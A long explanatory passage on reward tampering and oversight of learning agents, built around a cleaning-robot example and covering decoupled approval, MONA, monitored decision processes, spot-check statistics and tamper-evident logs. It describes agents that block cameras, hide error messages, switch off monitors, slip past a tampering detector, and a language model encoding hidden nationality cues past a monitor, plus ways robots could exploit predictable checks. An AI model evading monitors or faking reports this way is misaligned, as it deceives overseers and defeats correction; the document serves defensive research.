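| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
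| Benchmark with secure true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. The approval agents without decoupling mostly gathered apples, but they grabbed a block when their route took them past one. Myopic optimisation gave them no reason to seek out blocks, but it did not stop them from using a block within reach.

Approval and myopic optimisation together accounted for most of the improvement, cutting tampering from 78% to 18% in the policy-gradient version. Decoupling cut it further to 6%. The benchmark agent had the same rate even though it had nothing to gain from tampering, so these episodes were probably accidents, such as bumping into a block. Decoupled Q-learning had twice the benchmark's rate. The paper suggests that Q-learning's neural network may weaken the correction for query probability.

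When Uesato and colleagues tested the tampering detector on a separate standard agent, it caught every episode with tampering. But the agent that trained with the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The benefit of decoupling depends on the task. In a second REALab task, where the overseer's ratings did penalise tampering, the approval agents tampered in 1% of episodes without decoupling and in 1% to 3% with it. Across 1,000 randomly generated worlds with ten states and four actions each, the decoupled policy-gradient agent always earned at least 80% of its overseer's own return, while the non-decoupled agent did so in 35% of worlds.

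A cleaning robot may resemble those random worlds more than Unlock Door. In REALab, an agent can finish its task without touching the blocks, and Kumar and colleagues sometimes had to move the blocks nearer to the apples before agents discovered tampering. The cleaning robot navigates with the same camera that scores it, so it can tamper at every step. Kumar and colleagues consider REALab a valid but incomplete test, in which failure is a strong warning but success doesn't guarantee safety in the real world.

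These were all simulations, with a program acting as the overseer. They show that the algorithm can resist tampering when the ratings are good, but not that people can supply such ratings for a physical robot. Some physical set-ups need the protection less. Kumar and colleagues note that the machines that calculate rewards are often outside the robot's work area.

### When the cancellation fails

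Uesato and colleagues say their assumption about tampering is too strong for many real settings. It fails when corruption depends on the query. For example, a robot that talks a reviewer into accepting its shortcut raises the rating for that shortcut only.

Suppose the button adds 10 only to ratings of pressing. If the robot presses with probability $p$, queries about pressing receive $10p$ on average and queries about cleaning receive 1. At $p = 0.5$, pressing averages 5, so training favors it. When $p$ is below 0.1, cleaning is rated higher on average, and training makes pressing even rarer. Decoupling can therefore keep a rare bad behavior from becoming more common, but it can't remove one that is already common. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a weaker guarantee like this may explain the good results in REALab, where their assumption doesn't strictly hold, but they leave the proof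 to future work.

Now suppose the button replaces every rating with a 10. Half the ratings then carry no information, and the averages at 50/50 are 5.5 for cleaning and 5 for pressing. Cleaning still ranks higher, but the gap has halved, and it shrinks towards zero as pressing becomes more frequent. If one press fixes all later ratings at 10, the robot can learn nothing more from any query, because every answer is the same.

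Even an offset that cancels on average makes individual updates noisier. In the original button example, the standard deviation of a single update is 0.25 with honest ratings and about 3.7 with decoupled ones. The algorithm would therefore need about 220 times as many decoupled ratings to estimate the update's direction equally well. Subtracting the average rating before each update reduces the deviation to 2.5, which is still ten times the deviation with honest ratings.

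Human ratings are expensive, and the REALab agents trained for roughly 100 million steps. The company's ten reviewers, who together rate 2,000 steps a day, would need 137 years to rate them all. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point to other approval-based systems that learned Atari Bowling and simple Minecraft-style levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback.

Decoupling also makes the overseer's task harder. A reviewer who rates vacuuming after the robot has vacuumed can look at the floor, but under decoupling the reviewer may have to judge how good mopping would have been when the robot didn't mop. The ideal rating also depends on the robot's skill, so it changes as the robot learns. For example, carrying a full bucket across a carpet is sensible for a steady robot but a bad idea for one that spills.

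People can easily judge an action like "go to the sink", but they cannot usefully rate a change in the current to one motor. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend that people rate goals, such as locations, and leave the motor commands to a lower-level controller.

An overseer can demonstrate the right action instead of rating the robot's actions, but in REALab, tampering did more damage to demonstrations than to ratings. The program stored the demonstrated action as a whole number, so a shifted block could turn action 3 into action 4 and give the agent the wrong instruction. The same offset would cancel out of the ratings. Imitation agents trained through the blocks earned a quarter to a half of what they earned with secure feedback. Uesato and colleagues attribute most of this loss to the way they stored the feedback, so the result isn't a general argument against imitation.

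### Approval before execution

A more direct way to stop an action from affecting its own rating is to rate it first. The robot sends the overseer a description of its intended action, the overseer scores it, and the robot acts only afterward. If the action breaks the reward channel, the score has already arrived. The overseer can also block an action that scores too low, which decoupled approval does not allow.

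This protects each rating from the action it concerns, but not from earlier actions. A robot that pressed the button this morning still gets inflated ratings this afternoon. Myopic optimisation is therefore also necessary, so that the afternoon's ratings don't reinforce the morning's press.

Uesato and colleagues call this scheme impractical and use it mainly to explain decoupled approval. The robot has to wait for a person to answer before every action. The company's reviewers could approve 2,000 actions a day, or two for each robot. With decoupled approval, they can rate the queries whenever they have time while the robots keep working.

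### MONA: plans that take several steps

Some tampering takes more than one action. A robot might push a cupboard in front of a fixed camera, gain nothing at the time, and then collect false rewards for the rest of the week. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of plan.

An ordinary learner chooses its action at step $i$ to maximise the rewards of that step and all later ones. A MONA learner maximises only

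$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the task. The false rewards that come after the cupboard has moved don't count towards the decision to move it. The robot would move it only if the overseer thought that a good idea.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that, at step $i$, the learner can gain by influencing the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not by influencing any later state or reward. An ordinary learner can also gain by influencing later states and rewards.

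One test of MONA used a small grid world with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want one box in the hole, and the episode ends when the camera records it. But the agent can push a box in front of the camera and then get both boxes into the hole, which raises the reward for boxes from 1 to 2. Even 20 extra steps would reduce the total by only 0.2. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended.

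Another experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024. The model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. In this artificial data, the applicant's cash flow predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. A second model checked the rewritten text for mentions of nationality and imposed a penalty of up to 1.

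The average penalty was below 0.002 with either training method, so the monitor flagged almost nothing. Yet the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than it could have without using nationality. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on an application, its performance fell sharply. It had learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and to use that tone as a cue when it made the decision. The MONA model scored about as well as cash flow alone allows, and changing the nationality had no effect on it.

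This protection disappears if the approval depends on results. In one variant, a frozen copy of the model made the decision from each rewritten text, the outcome was used as the approval for the rewriting, and hidden signals about nationality reappeared. Similarly, if the company's reviewers rated how the robot moved a cupboard by its score at the end of the week, they would approve of blocking the camera. They have to judge whether the action makes sense to them when the robot takes it.

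A MONA robot therefore won't learn good plans that its overseer can't follow. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, which experts took for a blunder but which turned out to be brilliant. They thought this loss was too great to justify using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose failures designers could still detect and correct, and intended it for more capable systems.

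MONA also does not prevent tampering that takes a single step. The approval agents in REALab were also myopic, and they still grabbed any block within reach. Decoupling addresses single-step tampering, at least when the tampering changes all ratings alike, so it complements MONA.

How much a robot can do in one step depends on what the designers count as an action. If one action is "clean this room", the company's robots take 20,000 actions a day and the reviewers can rate a tenth of them. Rating a random tenth is enough to keep the average update in the right direction, though learning is slower. But a robot can face the wall and file a false report within an action that large. Smaller actions such as "go to the sink" give the robot less opportunity to do this and are easier to judge. But if each room takes 50 of them, the reviewers can rate only one in 500.

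## Spot checks: how often a human must look

Under any of these schemes, the company's reviewers can judge only a small part of what the robots do. Amodei and colleagues proposed an experiment in which the learner sees rewards on a random 10% of episodes but is scored on all of them, an example of what they call semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The learner could use only the rated episodes, but the company would then be throwing away 90% of its data. Alternatively, the learner could train a model on the rated episodes to predict the rewards of the others. Amodei and colleagues hoped this setup would also give the robot a reason not to hide a mess under a rug. To do well, the robot has to learn which readily available signals track the true reward, and hiding the mess would make such a signal unreliable.

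There, chance or the designer decides which episodes carry a reward. David Krueger and co-authors let the learner decide, in a 2020 paper called "Active Reinforcement Learning". At each step the agent can pay a fixed cost $c$ to see its reward. It earns the reward whether or not it looks, so its final score is

$$\sum_t r_t - c \cdot (\text{number of looks}).$$

Suppose mopping earns a reward of 0.7 per room, and vacuuming earns either 0.5 or 0.9 with equal probability. A human can find out which by looking at one vacuumed room. Half the time, the robot then switches from mopping to vacuuming and gains 0.2 per room, so the look adds an average of 0.1 per remaining room. If looking reduces the total reward by 5, it is worthwhile only when more than 50 rooms remain.

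### Monitored decision processes

Real supervision is seldom available for a fixed fee. The owner of a house may be out, or a sensor may cover only two rooms. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, therefore describe supervision as a second process that runs alongside the task. One step goes as follows:

1. The environment is in state $s^e$, the agent takes action $a^e$, and this produces a true reward $r^e$.
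2. The monitor has its own state $s^m$, such as "sensor on" or "owner at home", and the agent may take a monitor action $a^m$, such as asking for a rating.
3. The agent sees $\hat r^e \sim M(r^e, s^m, a^m)$, which is either a number or a blank, written $\bot$.
4. The agent also receives a monitor reward $r^m$, usually a small cost for being watched.

The robot's goal is to maximise the discounted sum of $r^e + r^m$, including every $r^e$ it never observes. If a household robot spills water while the owner is out, the spill still lowers this sum, even though nobody tells the robot off.

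The difficulty is how to count the reward for a move that no one watched. Parisi and colleagues give an example with three places, A, B and C. Moving from B to A gives a reward of −10 and moving back gives 2, while moving from B to C gives −1 and moving back gives 1. The best plan is to go back and forth between B and C, for a total of 0. But if the agent counts unwatched moves as 0 and can choose when to be watched, it goes to A unwatched and returns watched, recording a gain of 2 per round trip when the true total is −8.

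One study compared five ways of handling missing ratings in a grid of nine squares, where reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and each monitored step carries a penalty of 0.2. A second version of the task adds squares with a penalty of 10. In a third, the agent has to press a button in the grid to switch the monitor on or off, instead of asking for a rating. No method's final result varied across the 100 runs.

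| What the agent does with a blank | Simple grid | With penalty squares | With penalties and button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts it as 0 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Skips the update | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Learns task and monitoring values separately, maximises their sum | Optimal | Optimal | Fails |
| Learns them separately, puts the task first | Optimal | Optimal | Fails |
| Fills it in from a reward model | Optimal | Optimal | Optimal |

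The agent that counted missing ratings as 0 walked across the penalty squares unmonitored and asked for a rating only when it was about to reach the goal. The agent that ignored missing ratings asked to be monitored all the time and moved at random when the monitor was off.

The reward model in the last row is a table that stores, for each environment state and action, the average of the rewards seen there, $R(s^e, a^e)$. The learning algorithm uses $R(s^e, a^e) + r^m$ at every step. The table doesn't record whether anyone was watching, so once the agent has seen a penalty of 10 on a square, it uses that figure on unwatched visits too. Learning took up to twice as long as it did when every reward was visible.

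### Rewards that are hard to see, or never seen

A learner often has to take a suboptimal action before it can see a reward. In *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) describe a corridor with a small coin near the start and a large one at the far end, where the agent must press a button, which carries a penalty, to see what either coin is worth. Many standard algorithms explore by assuming that anything untested is highly rewarding until they observe otherwise. In this corridor, such an agent assumes both coins are equally good, so it sees no reason to accept the penalty for pressing the button. It never observes a reward that would correct its assumption, and it keeps taking the nearer coin forever.

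The new method ignores rewards when it explores. It finds the combination of state and action that the agent has tried least often and goes there by the quickest route it has learned, doing this less often as the counts rise. The tests used five kinds of monitor, one of which hid half of all nonzero rewards at random. Even this simple monitor made the optimistic learner settle on poor policies. Only the new method found the best policy in most runs across all the environments and monitors.

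Some rewards may stay hidden however long the agent tries. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, have the agent assume the worst about any reward it has never seen. By itself this would stop it from looking, so the algorithm sets aside some episodes just for finding unseen rewards. In those episodes it favours actions with a good remaining chance of revealing one. After $N$ failed attempts, the highest chance still plausible is

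$$\mu = 1 - e^{-\beta/N},$$

where $\beta$ sets the level of confidence. With $\beta = 3$, which corresponds to 95%, 300 failures push $\mu$ below 1%.

The algorithm did better than its predecessor on 43 of 48 test problems and about equally well on the other five. It also found the best cautious policy when the monitor revealed a reward only 5% of the time it was switched on. The bound on learning time grows as $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. Kazemipour and colleagues argue that this dependence is essentially unavoidable. If the company checked one report in 500 instead of one in ten, the bound would be 50 times larger.

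A robot that never sees the same room twice can't rely on a table of rewards, so it needs a neural network to generalise from rooms that people checked to rooms that they didn't. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested this with a simulated plant-watering robot. The robot saw its rewards only in the left half of a room, and it learned to water plants equally well in both halves. Then they added cacti to the right half, where watering a cactus gave a reward of -1. The cacti looked different from the other plants in the robot's input, but the robot watered them about as often because it had never seen a reward for watering one.

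To make the robot more careful, they trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. At each training step, they drew ten of these models and used only the one with the lowest scores. The models tend to agree about familiar plants and disagree about unfamiliar ones, so using the lowest scores discourages the robot from watering unfamiliar plants. Without this method, the robot watered one unfamiliar kind of plant about four times per episode. With it, the robot watered that kind a fifth as often and watered ordinary plants slightly more. It would also neglect an unfamiliar plant that needed water.

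A reward model trained on reviewers' verdicts can be wrong about any kind of room they never enter, without anyone noticing. At a cleaning company, for example, reviewers might skip the locked laboratories and the top floor because these take longer to reach.

### When the reward shown is false

All these methods assume a truthful monitor, one that shows either the true reward or a blank. Kazemipour and colleagues make this assumption to exclude cases such as a monitor that always returns 0, and Mohammedalamen and Bowling leave noisy or adversarial rewards to future work.

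The cleaning robot breaks this assumption because it receives a 1, not a blank, when its camera faces the wall. A reward model would average in that 1 as if it were correct. The company can still use the framework by treating all the robots' own scores as blanks and only the reviewers' 2,000 verdicts as observed rewards. Some of the reports that reviewers check will come from robots facing walls. If the reviewers inspect those floors in person, the model can learn that a view of plain wall goes with a 0, but if they only look at the robots' photographs, their verdicts may be as wrong as the robots' scores.

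The other weak point is that the robot can influence whether anyone watches. In a monitored decision process, the monitor's next state can depend on what the robot does, and when being watched lowers the robot's reward, the best policy avoids it. In the button grid, optimal behaviour includes switching the monitor off on the way to the goal. This does no harm within the model, because by then the agent has learned the true rewards and they never change. But a company that wants to notice a clouded lens next month can't allow it. Parisi and colleagues write that an agent should not learn to escape bad feedback by avoiding supervision or damaging sensors.

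The company should not penalize the robot for being checked, and the chance of a check should not depend on anything the robot can do. Both are easy to arrange when a computer outside the robot randomly picks which reports to check.

### The penalty that makes a false report unprofitable

Checks also change what pays. Suppose a false report gains the robot $g$ if nobody checks it and costs $L$ if a reviewer catches it, compared with admitting that the room is dirty. If reviewers check each report with probability $p$, a false report earns on average

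$$(1-p)\,g - pL,$$

which is zero or less when

$$p \ge \frac{g}{g+L}.$$

The company checks 10% of reports, and a false report gains 1, so $L$ must be at least 9. If reviewers miss 30% of the false reports they check, the chance of being caught falls to 7% and $L$ must be about 13.3. If the company instead did a thorough two-hour inspection of one report in 500, $L$ would have to be at least 499, even if the inspectors missed nothing.

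The required penalty also depends on how much reward honest work earns. In the earlier example, scrubbing earned 0.8 on average and facing the wall earned 1. With 10% of reports checked, a penalty of 1 lowers the average reward for facing the wall to $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, the same as for scrubbing. The full penalty of 9 is needed only when the stain won't come out and honest work earns nothing. *Checking the Checkers* similarly found that hacking emerged most readily where legitimate reward was scarce.

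The robot may also be able to influence whether its reports get checked. If it learned to file false reports at night, when only 2% are checked, each one would earn an average of $0.98 - 0.02 \times 9 = 0.80$ despite the penalty of 9. Similarly, if a locked door prevents a check and brings no penalty, the robot gains by locking doors. The company could count a blocked check as a failed one, but it would then also penalize robots for doors that someone else locked.

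Economists and game theorists worked out much of this for people. In 1979 Robert Townsend analysed a problem he called costly state verification, in which only the borrower knows how well a business has done and the lender must pay to find out. If the lender must decide in advance which claims to verify, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The borrower pays a fixed sum, and the lender inspects the books only if the borrower claims to be unable to pay. The lender therefore verifies only the claims that a borrower would gain by faking. By the same logic, the company needs to check "task done" reports but can mostly skip admissions of failure. Townsend also showed that verifying at random can be cheaper still.

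Inspection games, which researchers developed in the 1960s for arms control, show why adjusting the rate of checks is risky. Suppose a check costs the company 1 and catching a false report saves it 20. Checking is then worthwhile only while more than 5% of reports are false. If the company decides each day whether to check, the two sides settle at a point where 5% of reports are false. A harsher penalty doesn't lower that figure and only lets the company check less often. The company can avoid this by committing in advance to a rate high enough that false reports earn less than honest ones, and keeping to it even after months in which the checks find nothing. The same applies to robots in training, because false reports start to earn more than honest ones again if the company relaxes its checks.

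But the borrower in these models knows the rules, whereas a robot has to receive the penalty in training before it can learn from it. If 10% of reports are checked, there is a 12% chance that none of the robot's first 20 false reports gets checked. If one in 500 is checked, the chance is 96%. Rare, heavy penalties also make learning noisier. The average return on a false report is zero under both schemes, but the standard deviation is 3 when 10% of reports are checked and about 22 when one in 500 is.

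When reviewers make mistakes, heavy penalties also fall on honest robots. With $L = 13.3$ and reviewers who wrongly reject 5% of the true reports they check, a true report is worth 0.93 on average instead of 1. If they rejected 38%, as the language model that Nik Khah tested did, a true report would be worth 0.46.

### How many checks it takes to find a false report

If a fraction $f$ of reports is false and reviewers check $n$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

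$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

To have a 95% chance of catching at least one false report, the company needs $n = \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-f)$ checks, where $f$ is the false-report rate. If 1% of reports across the fleet are false, $n$ is 299, or about 15% of one day's reviews. The 300 failed attempts in Kazemipour and colleagues' formula come from the same calculation. If reviewers miss 30% of false reports, the company needs 427 checks.

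Measuring the rate of false reports takes more checks than finding one. If 2,000 checks turn up 20 false reports, the best estimate is 1%, but anything from about 0.6% to 1.4% is plausible, or roughly 110 to 290 false reports a day. Even if all 2,000 checks in a day find no false reports, there could still be nearly 30 among the 18,000 reports that nobody checked.

Finding the robot responsible is slower, because each robot gets only two checks a day on average. It takes 29 checks, or about 15 days, to have a 95% chance of catching a robot that falsifies 10% of its reports. By then it has filed 300 reports, 30 of them false. A robot that falsifies 1% would take about 150 days to catch. If each inspection took two hours, each robot would be checked only once every 25 days, and catching the one that falsifies 10% would take about two years.

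If 1% of reports from a fleet of a thousand robots are false, ten robots could be falsifying everything, or all thousand could each be falsifying one report in a hundred. A fleet-wide sample detects both cases equally well. Looking at each robot's results separately would expose the ten within a few days, but the thousand would appear to be making occasional slips unless someone pooled their results. Pooling matters most when the whole fleet shares one fault.

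### Which reports to check

If reviewers choose reports purely at random, most of the ones they check are reports that nobody has reason to doubt. Suppose software flags 1,000 of the day's 20,000 reports because the robot finished suspiciously fast, and 100 of these are false. Another 95 false reports are among the 19,000 that were not flagged. Reviewers who check 2,000 reports at random would catch about 20 false ones. If they instead check every flagged report and a random 1,000 of the rest, they would catch about 105.

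Checking flagged reports more often also has drawbacks. An unflagged report now has a one in 19 chance of a check, so the penalty needed to deter a false one rises from 9 to 18. The raw results also become misleading, because 105 failures in 2,000 checks gives a rate of 5.25% when the true rate is just under 1%. To correct this, the company has to count each of the five failures from the unflagged group 19 times, which brings the total back to 195. The flag may also stop working, because if finishing fast brings a check and a penalty, training will favour robots that wait a few minutes before they report.

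Uncertainty-based selection sends reviewers to the episodes where a reward model's predictions are least certain, such as those where the 500 models in the plant experiment would give different scores. This is probably the best use of a check if the goal is to improve the model, since it learns more from a verdict on an unfamiliar room than from another on a familiar one. But it is a poor way to catch tampering. If every earlier episode in front of the wall received a 1, all the models will give the next one a high score, and no reviewer will check it.

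Some checks must therefore stay random and unpredictable to the robot. If reviewers always checked the first two reports of the day, a robot could learn to clean those two rooms and falsify the other 18 reports. Drawing exactly two reports per robot at random has a subtler flaw, because once the robot has received two results, it can tell that no one will check the rest of that day's reports. It's safer to select each report independently with a 10% chance, after the robot has filed it, and to withhold the results until the end of the day.

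### Do penalties teach accurate reporting?

A penalty can make false reports rarer or just harder to find. Both outcomes occurred in the grid experiments by Parisi and colleagues, where two agents faced the same penalty squares but handled unrated steps differently. The agent with a reward model avoided the squares whether or not the monitor was on, while the agent that counted missing ratings as 0 crossed them when the monitor was off. The watering robot also behaved well in the unwatched half of the room, which is further evidence that lessons learned under supervision can carry over to unsupervised situations.

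Those monitors never made a mistake, though, and fallible detectors have done worse. The REALab agent trained against a tampering detector and Farquhar and colleagues' loan model both learned to get past their detectors. None of these experiments involved a physical robot, but a human reviewer with a photograph seems more like a fallible detector than a perfect monitor.

The penalty of 13.3 is also based on the assumption that reviewers miss 30% of false reports at random. If they instead always spot dirt in plain view and never spot dirt under a rug, a penalty of 9 is enough to stop false reports about visible dirt, but no penalty can stop those about hidden dirt. Training would then shift the robots from leaving visible dirt to leaving hidden dirt, and the rate of failed checks would fall to zero while rooms stayed dirty.

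The company could test for this by assigning one reviewer to inspect four randomly chosen rooms a day, including under the rugs, for two hours each. If 10% of the rooms had dirt under a rug, the reviewer would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them in about eight working days.

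## Evidence the robot does not control

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes simulated robots trained on human judgements instead of a programmed reward. A person compared two short clips of a robot's behaviour and picked the better one. A program fitted a reward function to these choices, and the robot trained on that function while the person kept comparing new clips. OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that a simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour.

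The simulated claw described earlier, which only appeared to grasp an object, comes from the same work. The example is old, the simulation was small, and the problem was easy to fix. It is still instructive because the camera worked and the evaluators answered sincerely, but the image did not show how far away the object was.

### When evaluators see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a general theory of such cases. A robot passes through a sequence of states $s$, but the evaluator sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a video or a log. The evaluator considers which sequences $s'$ could have produced that observation, gives each a probability $B(s' \mid O(s))$, and rates the average of their true returns $G$:

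$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\; G(s').$$

Training that treats these ratings as the truth maximises $G_{\text{obs}}$, which measures how good the behaviour looks. The gap between looks and truth has two parts. The overestimation error $E^+$ is the amount by which the evaluator rates a sequence too high, and the underestimation error $E^-$ is the amount by which the evaluator rates it too low. Averaged over everything a policy does,

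$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar E^+ - \bar E^-,$$

where $J$ is the policy's true average return and $J_{\text{obs}}$ is its apparent one.

Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparing a policy with the truly best one. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better than the best policy and evaluators overestimate it by more. It shows *overjustification* if it truly earns less than the best policy and evaluators underestimate it by less, because it spends effort on looking good. Lang and colleagues prove that if the best-looking policy is not the truly best one, it must have at least one of these faults. The best-looking policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so by the equation its $\bar E^+ - \bar E^-$ must be larger. That requires a higher $\bar E^+$, which is deceptive inflation, a lower $\bar E^-$, which is overjustification, or both.

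In one of the paper's examples, a software agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install a second package. Installing the driver alone is worth 1, and installing both is worth 11. If the second installation fails, the total is −4, or −9 if the agent also hides the error message. The paper doesn't specify the extra penalty for hiding, so the 5 used here is only an example. The evaluator sees only the log. When the log doesn't mention the second package, either the agent never tried to install it or it tried, failed and hid the error. The table compares an evaluator who then gives a hidden failure a probability of 20% with one who gives it 80%.

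| Chance that the installation works | Policy | True return | Looks like, at 20% suspicion | Looks like, at 80% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stop after the driver | 1 | −1 | −7 |
| 50% | Install openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Install and hide errors | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 20% | Stop after the driver | 1 | −1 | −7 |
| 20% | Install openly | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 20% | Install and hide errors | −5 | 1.4 | −3.4 |

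In both cases, an evaluator who trusts the agent teaches it to hide errors, which is called deceptive inflation. A suspicious evaluator corrects this when the installation has an even chance of working. When the installation will probably fail, the agent should stop after the driver, but a suspicious evaluator judges a silent log so harshly that the agent learns to attempt the installation openly and fail, which is called overjustification. With an extra penalty of $r$ for hiding, the agent's behavior changes when the evaluator's suspicion reaches $5/(5+r)$, which is 50% here.

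For a cleaning robot, a photograph without visible dirt is the equivalent of the silent log. If reviewers trusted such photographs, the robot would learn to choose angles that hide dirt. If they were very suspicious, it might learn to scrub a permanent stain in view of the camera when it should have moved on to the next room. Lang and colleagues note that the problem would disappear if evaluators knew the robot's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, because they could then discount clean pictures by the right amount. Reviewers at the cleaning company would have to inspect rooms to estimate that discount.

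### Modelling what the evaluator believes

If designers know what evaluators tend to believe, they can correct for it in training. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator in four versions of their installation examples. Ordinary training missed the best policy in all four, while training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the ratings in that case were compatible with several reward functions.

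This ambiguity remains even with unlimited ratings. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, the ratings determine only the average of their values. An average of 11 is consistent with a value of 11 for each case, but also with 0 for the installation that left error messages visible and 22 for the one that suppressed them. An agent trained on the second pair of values would always suppress error messages.

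Nobody forms a probability for every possible history of a room, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of features instead. An evaluator who sees observation $o$ believes each feature $\omega$ to be present to some degree $\epsilon_\omega(o)$, and gives the rating

$$G_O(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R_\omega,$$

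where $R_\omega$ is how much the evaluator likes that feature. In the case of the simulated claw, designers who knew that people believed it was grasping the ball could credit the good rating to grasping instead of hovering.

In one of their examples, a reviewer rates code samples and overlooks a security hole in one of them. If the reviewer never notices a hole, the ratings contain no information about the value of $R_\omega$ for security holes, and a function that rewards holes fits them perfectly. Adding one sample in which the reviewer does notice a hole determines that value, even if the reviewer still misses the hole in the first sample. In general, the ratings are enough to determine $R_\omega$ when the combinations of features that people believe they see cover all the combinations that can occur.

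A reviewer at the cleaning company might rate a room 1 without knowing that there is dirt under the rug. In a second room, a colleague lifts the rug, and the reviewer sees dirt and gives a 0. The designers can work out that hidden dirt should lower a rating by 1 point and correct the first rating to 0, but only if they know that the first room also had dirt under its rug. Lang and Forré assume that designers know which features each episode really has. They propose large pretrained models as an approximate source of this knowledge, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the proposal. The company still needs a way to check for dirt under the rugs.

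### Cameras and instruments out of the robot's reach

A ceiling camera keeps showing the floor when the robot turns its own camera to the wall, as long as the robot can't touch the ceiling camera or reach its network. Outside cameras have exposed a robot fleet's errors in practice, but a robot can still block their view with a cupboard or push a rug over the dirt. If a reward model scores the video, its output may not show that part of the view is missing.

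Covering every office with cameras would be expensive, and the people who work there might object. The company could install them in a tenth of the rooms, but the robots might then learn to clean those rooms properly and neglect the others. Staff could make this harder by moving portable cameras to randomly chosen rooms, as long as the robots can't tell which rooms have cameras.

Several sensors are better than one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each camera misses the dirt in 10% of dirty rooms. Two cameras with independent errors both miss it in 1% of dirty rooms, and three all miss it in 0.1%. Now suppose that in 5% of dirty rooms the dirt is under a rug, where no camera can see it, and that each camera still misses it in 10% of the rest. Two cameras then both miss the dirt in about 6% of dirty rooms, and three all miss it in about 5.1%. Adding more cameras cannot bring the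 rate below 5%.

A different kind of instrument can lower that limit. A scale in the docking station could weigh the robot's dust container after each room. If the robot reports that it vacuumed a very dirty room but its container is no heavier, something is wrong, whatever the cameras show. But the scale would not detect a robot picking up the same dust twice.

When two instruments disagree, the company needs to know whether one has failed or something unusual happened. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) treats these as different changes to a diagram of causes and effects. A measurement anomaly is an error in the recorded value, such as a sensor malfunction, while a mechanistic anomaly is a change in the process itself. If a dirt sensor drops to zero while the dust container keeps filling at the usual rate, the sensor has probably failed. If the container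 also stops filling, the floor may be clean, or the vacuum may have stopped working.

### Testing a sensor with a challenge

A supervisor can test whether a sensor is responding to the world by changing something in the world and checking the reading. "PyCRA" (Shoukry et al., 2015) applies this test to active sensors, which send out a signal and measure what comes back. The sensor switches its signal off at random moments. If it still measures a response, someone is feeding it a false one. An attacker can't avoid detection completely, because any device needs some time to detect that the signal has stopped.

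A camera sends out no signal, but the company could provide one with a small projector on the ceiling. Just before the robot takes its final photograph, the projector lights up one of 16 squares on the floor, and the company's server checks that the photograph shows the right square. A robot facing the wall would pass by chance one time in 16, and would pass three rounds in a row one time in 4,096. A simple flash of light would be a poor test because it would also light up the wall.

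Passing the test shows that the camera had a view of that part of the floor at that moment, but not that the floor was clean or that the robot hadn't covered the dirt. If the challenge came a minute before the photograph, the robot could look at the floor for the challenge and turn to the wall before the photograph.

### Signed logs and hardware attestation

A robot with write access to its own log could change a 0 to a 1 after filing a report. Cryptography can make such changes detectable. A hash function $H$ turns any text into a short fingerprint, and each log entry $m_i$ receives a fingerprint that also depends on the one before it:

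$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, m_i).$$

If someone changes the seventh of a robot's 20 daily reports, the seventh fingerprint changes and so do the 13 after it. A robot that controls the whole log could recompute them all, so it has to send each fingerprint to the company's server when it files the report. The server can then detect any change to an earlier report, which makes the log append-only in practice. If the robot also signs each report with a secret key stored in a protected chip, the server can check which robot the report came from.

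A robot that works offline in a basement can't send its fingerprints immediately. In the late 1990s, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described a way for such machines to keep logs using a secret key that changes after every entry. The machine computes the next key from the current one and then erases the old one, so an intruder who takes control at noon can't forge the morning's entries.

A signed log shows that nobody altered a record after it was made, but the record may have been false from the start. A robot that faces the wall and records a reward of 1 still produces a valid signature and an unbroken chain. If the camera signs each image itself, the protection begins at capture, so the robot's software can no longer substitute an old photograph unnoticed. The robot can still point the camera at a wall, however, and the resulting image will have a valid signature.

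Hardware attestation lets the company check the software in between. Before each program starts, the robot's security chip receives the program's fingerprint and adds it to a running fingerprint that programs can extend but not reset. The company's server sends the robot a random number, and the chip signs it together with the running fingerprint. The server compares the running fingerprint with those of approved software. The random number prevents the robot from reusing an earlier answer.

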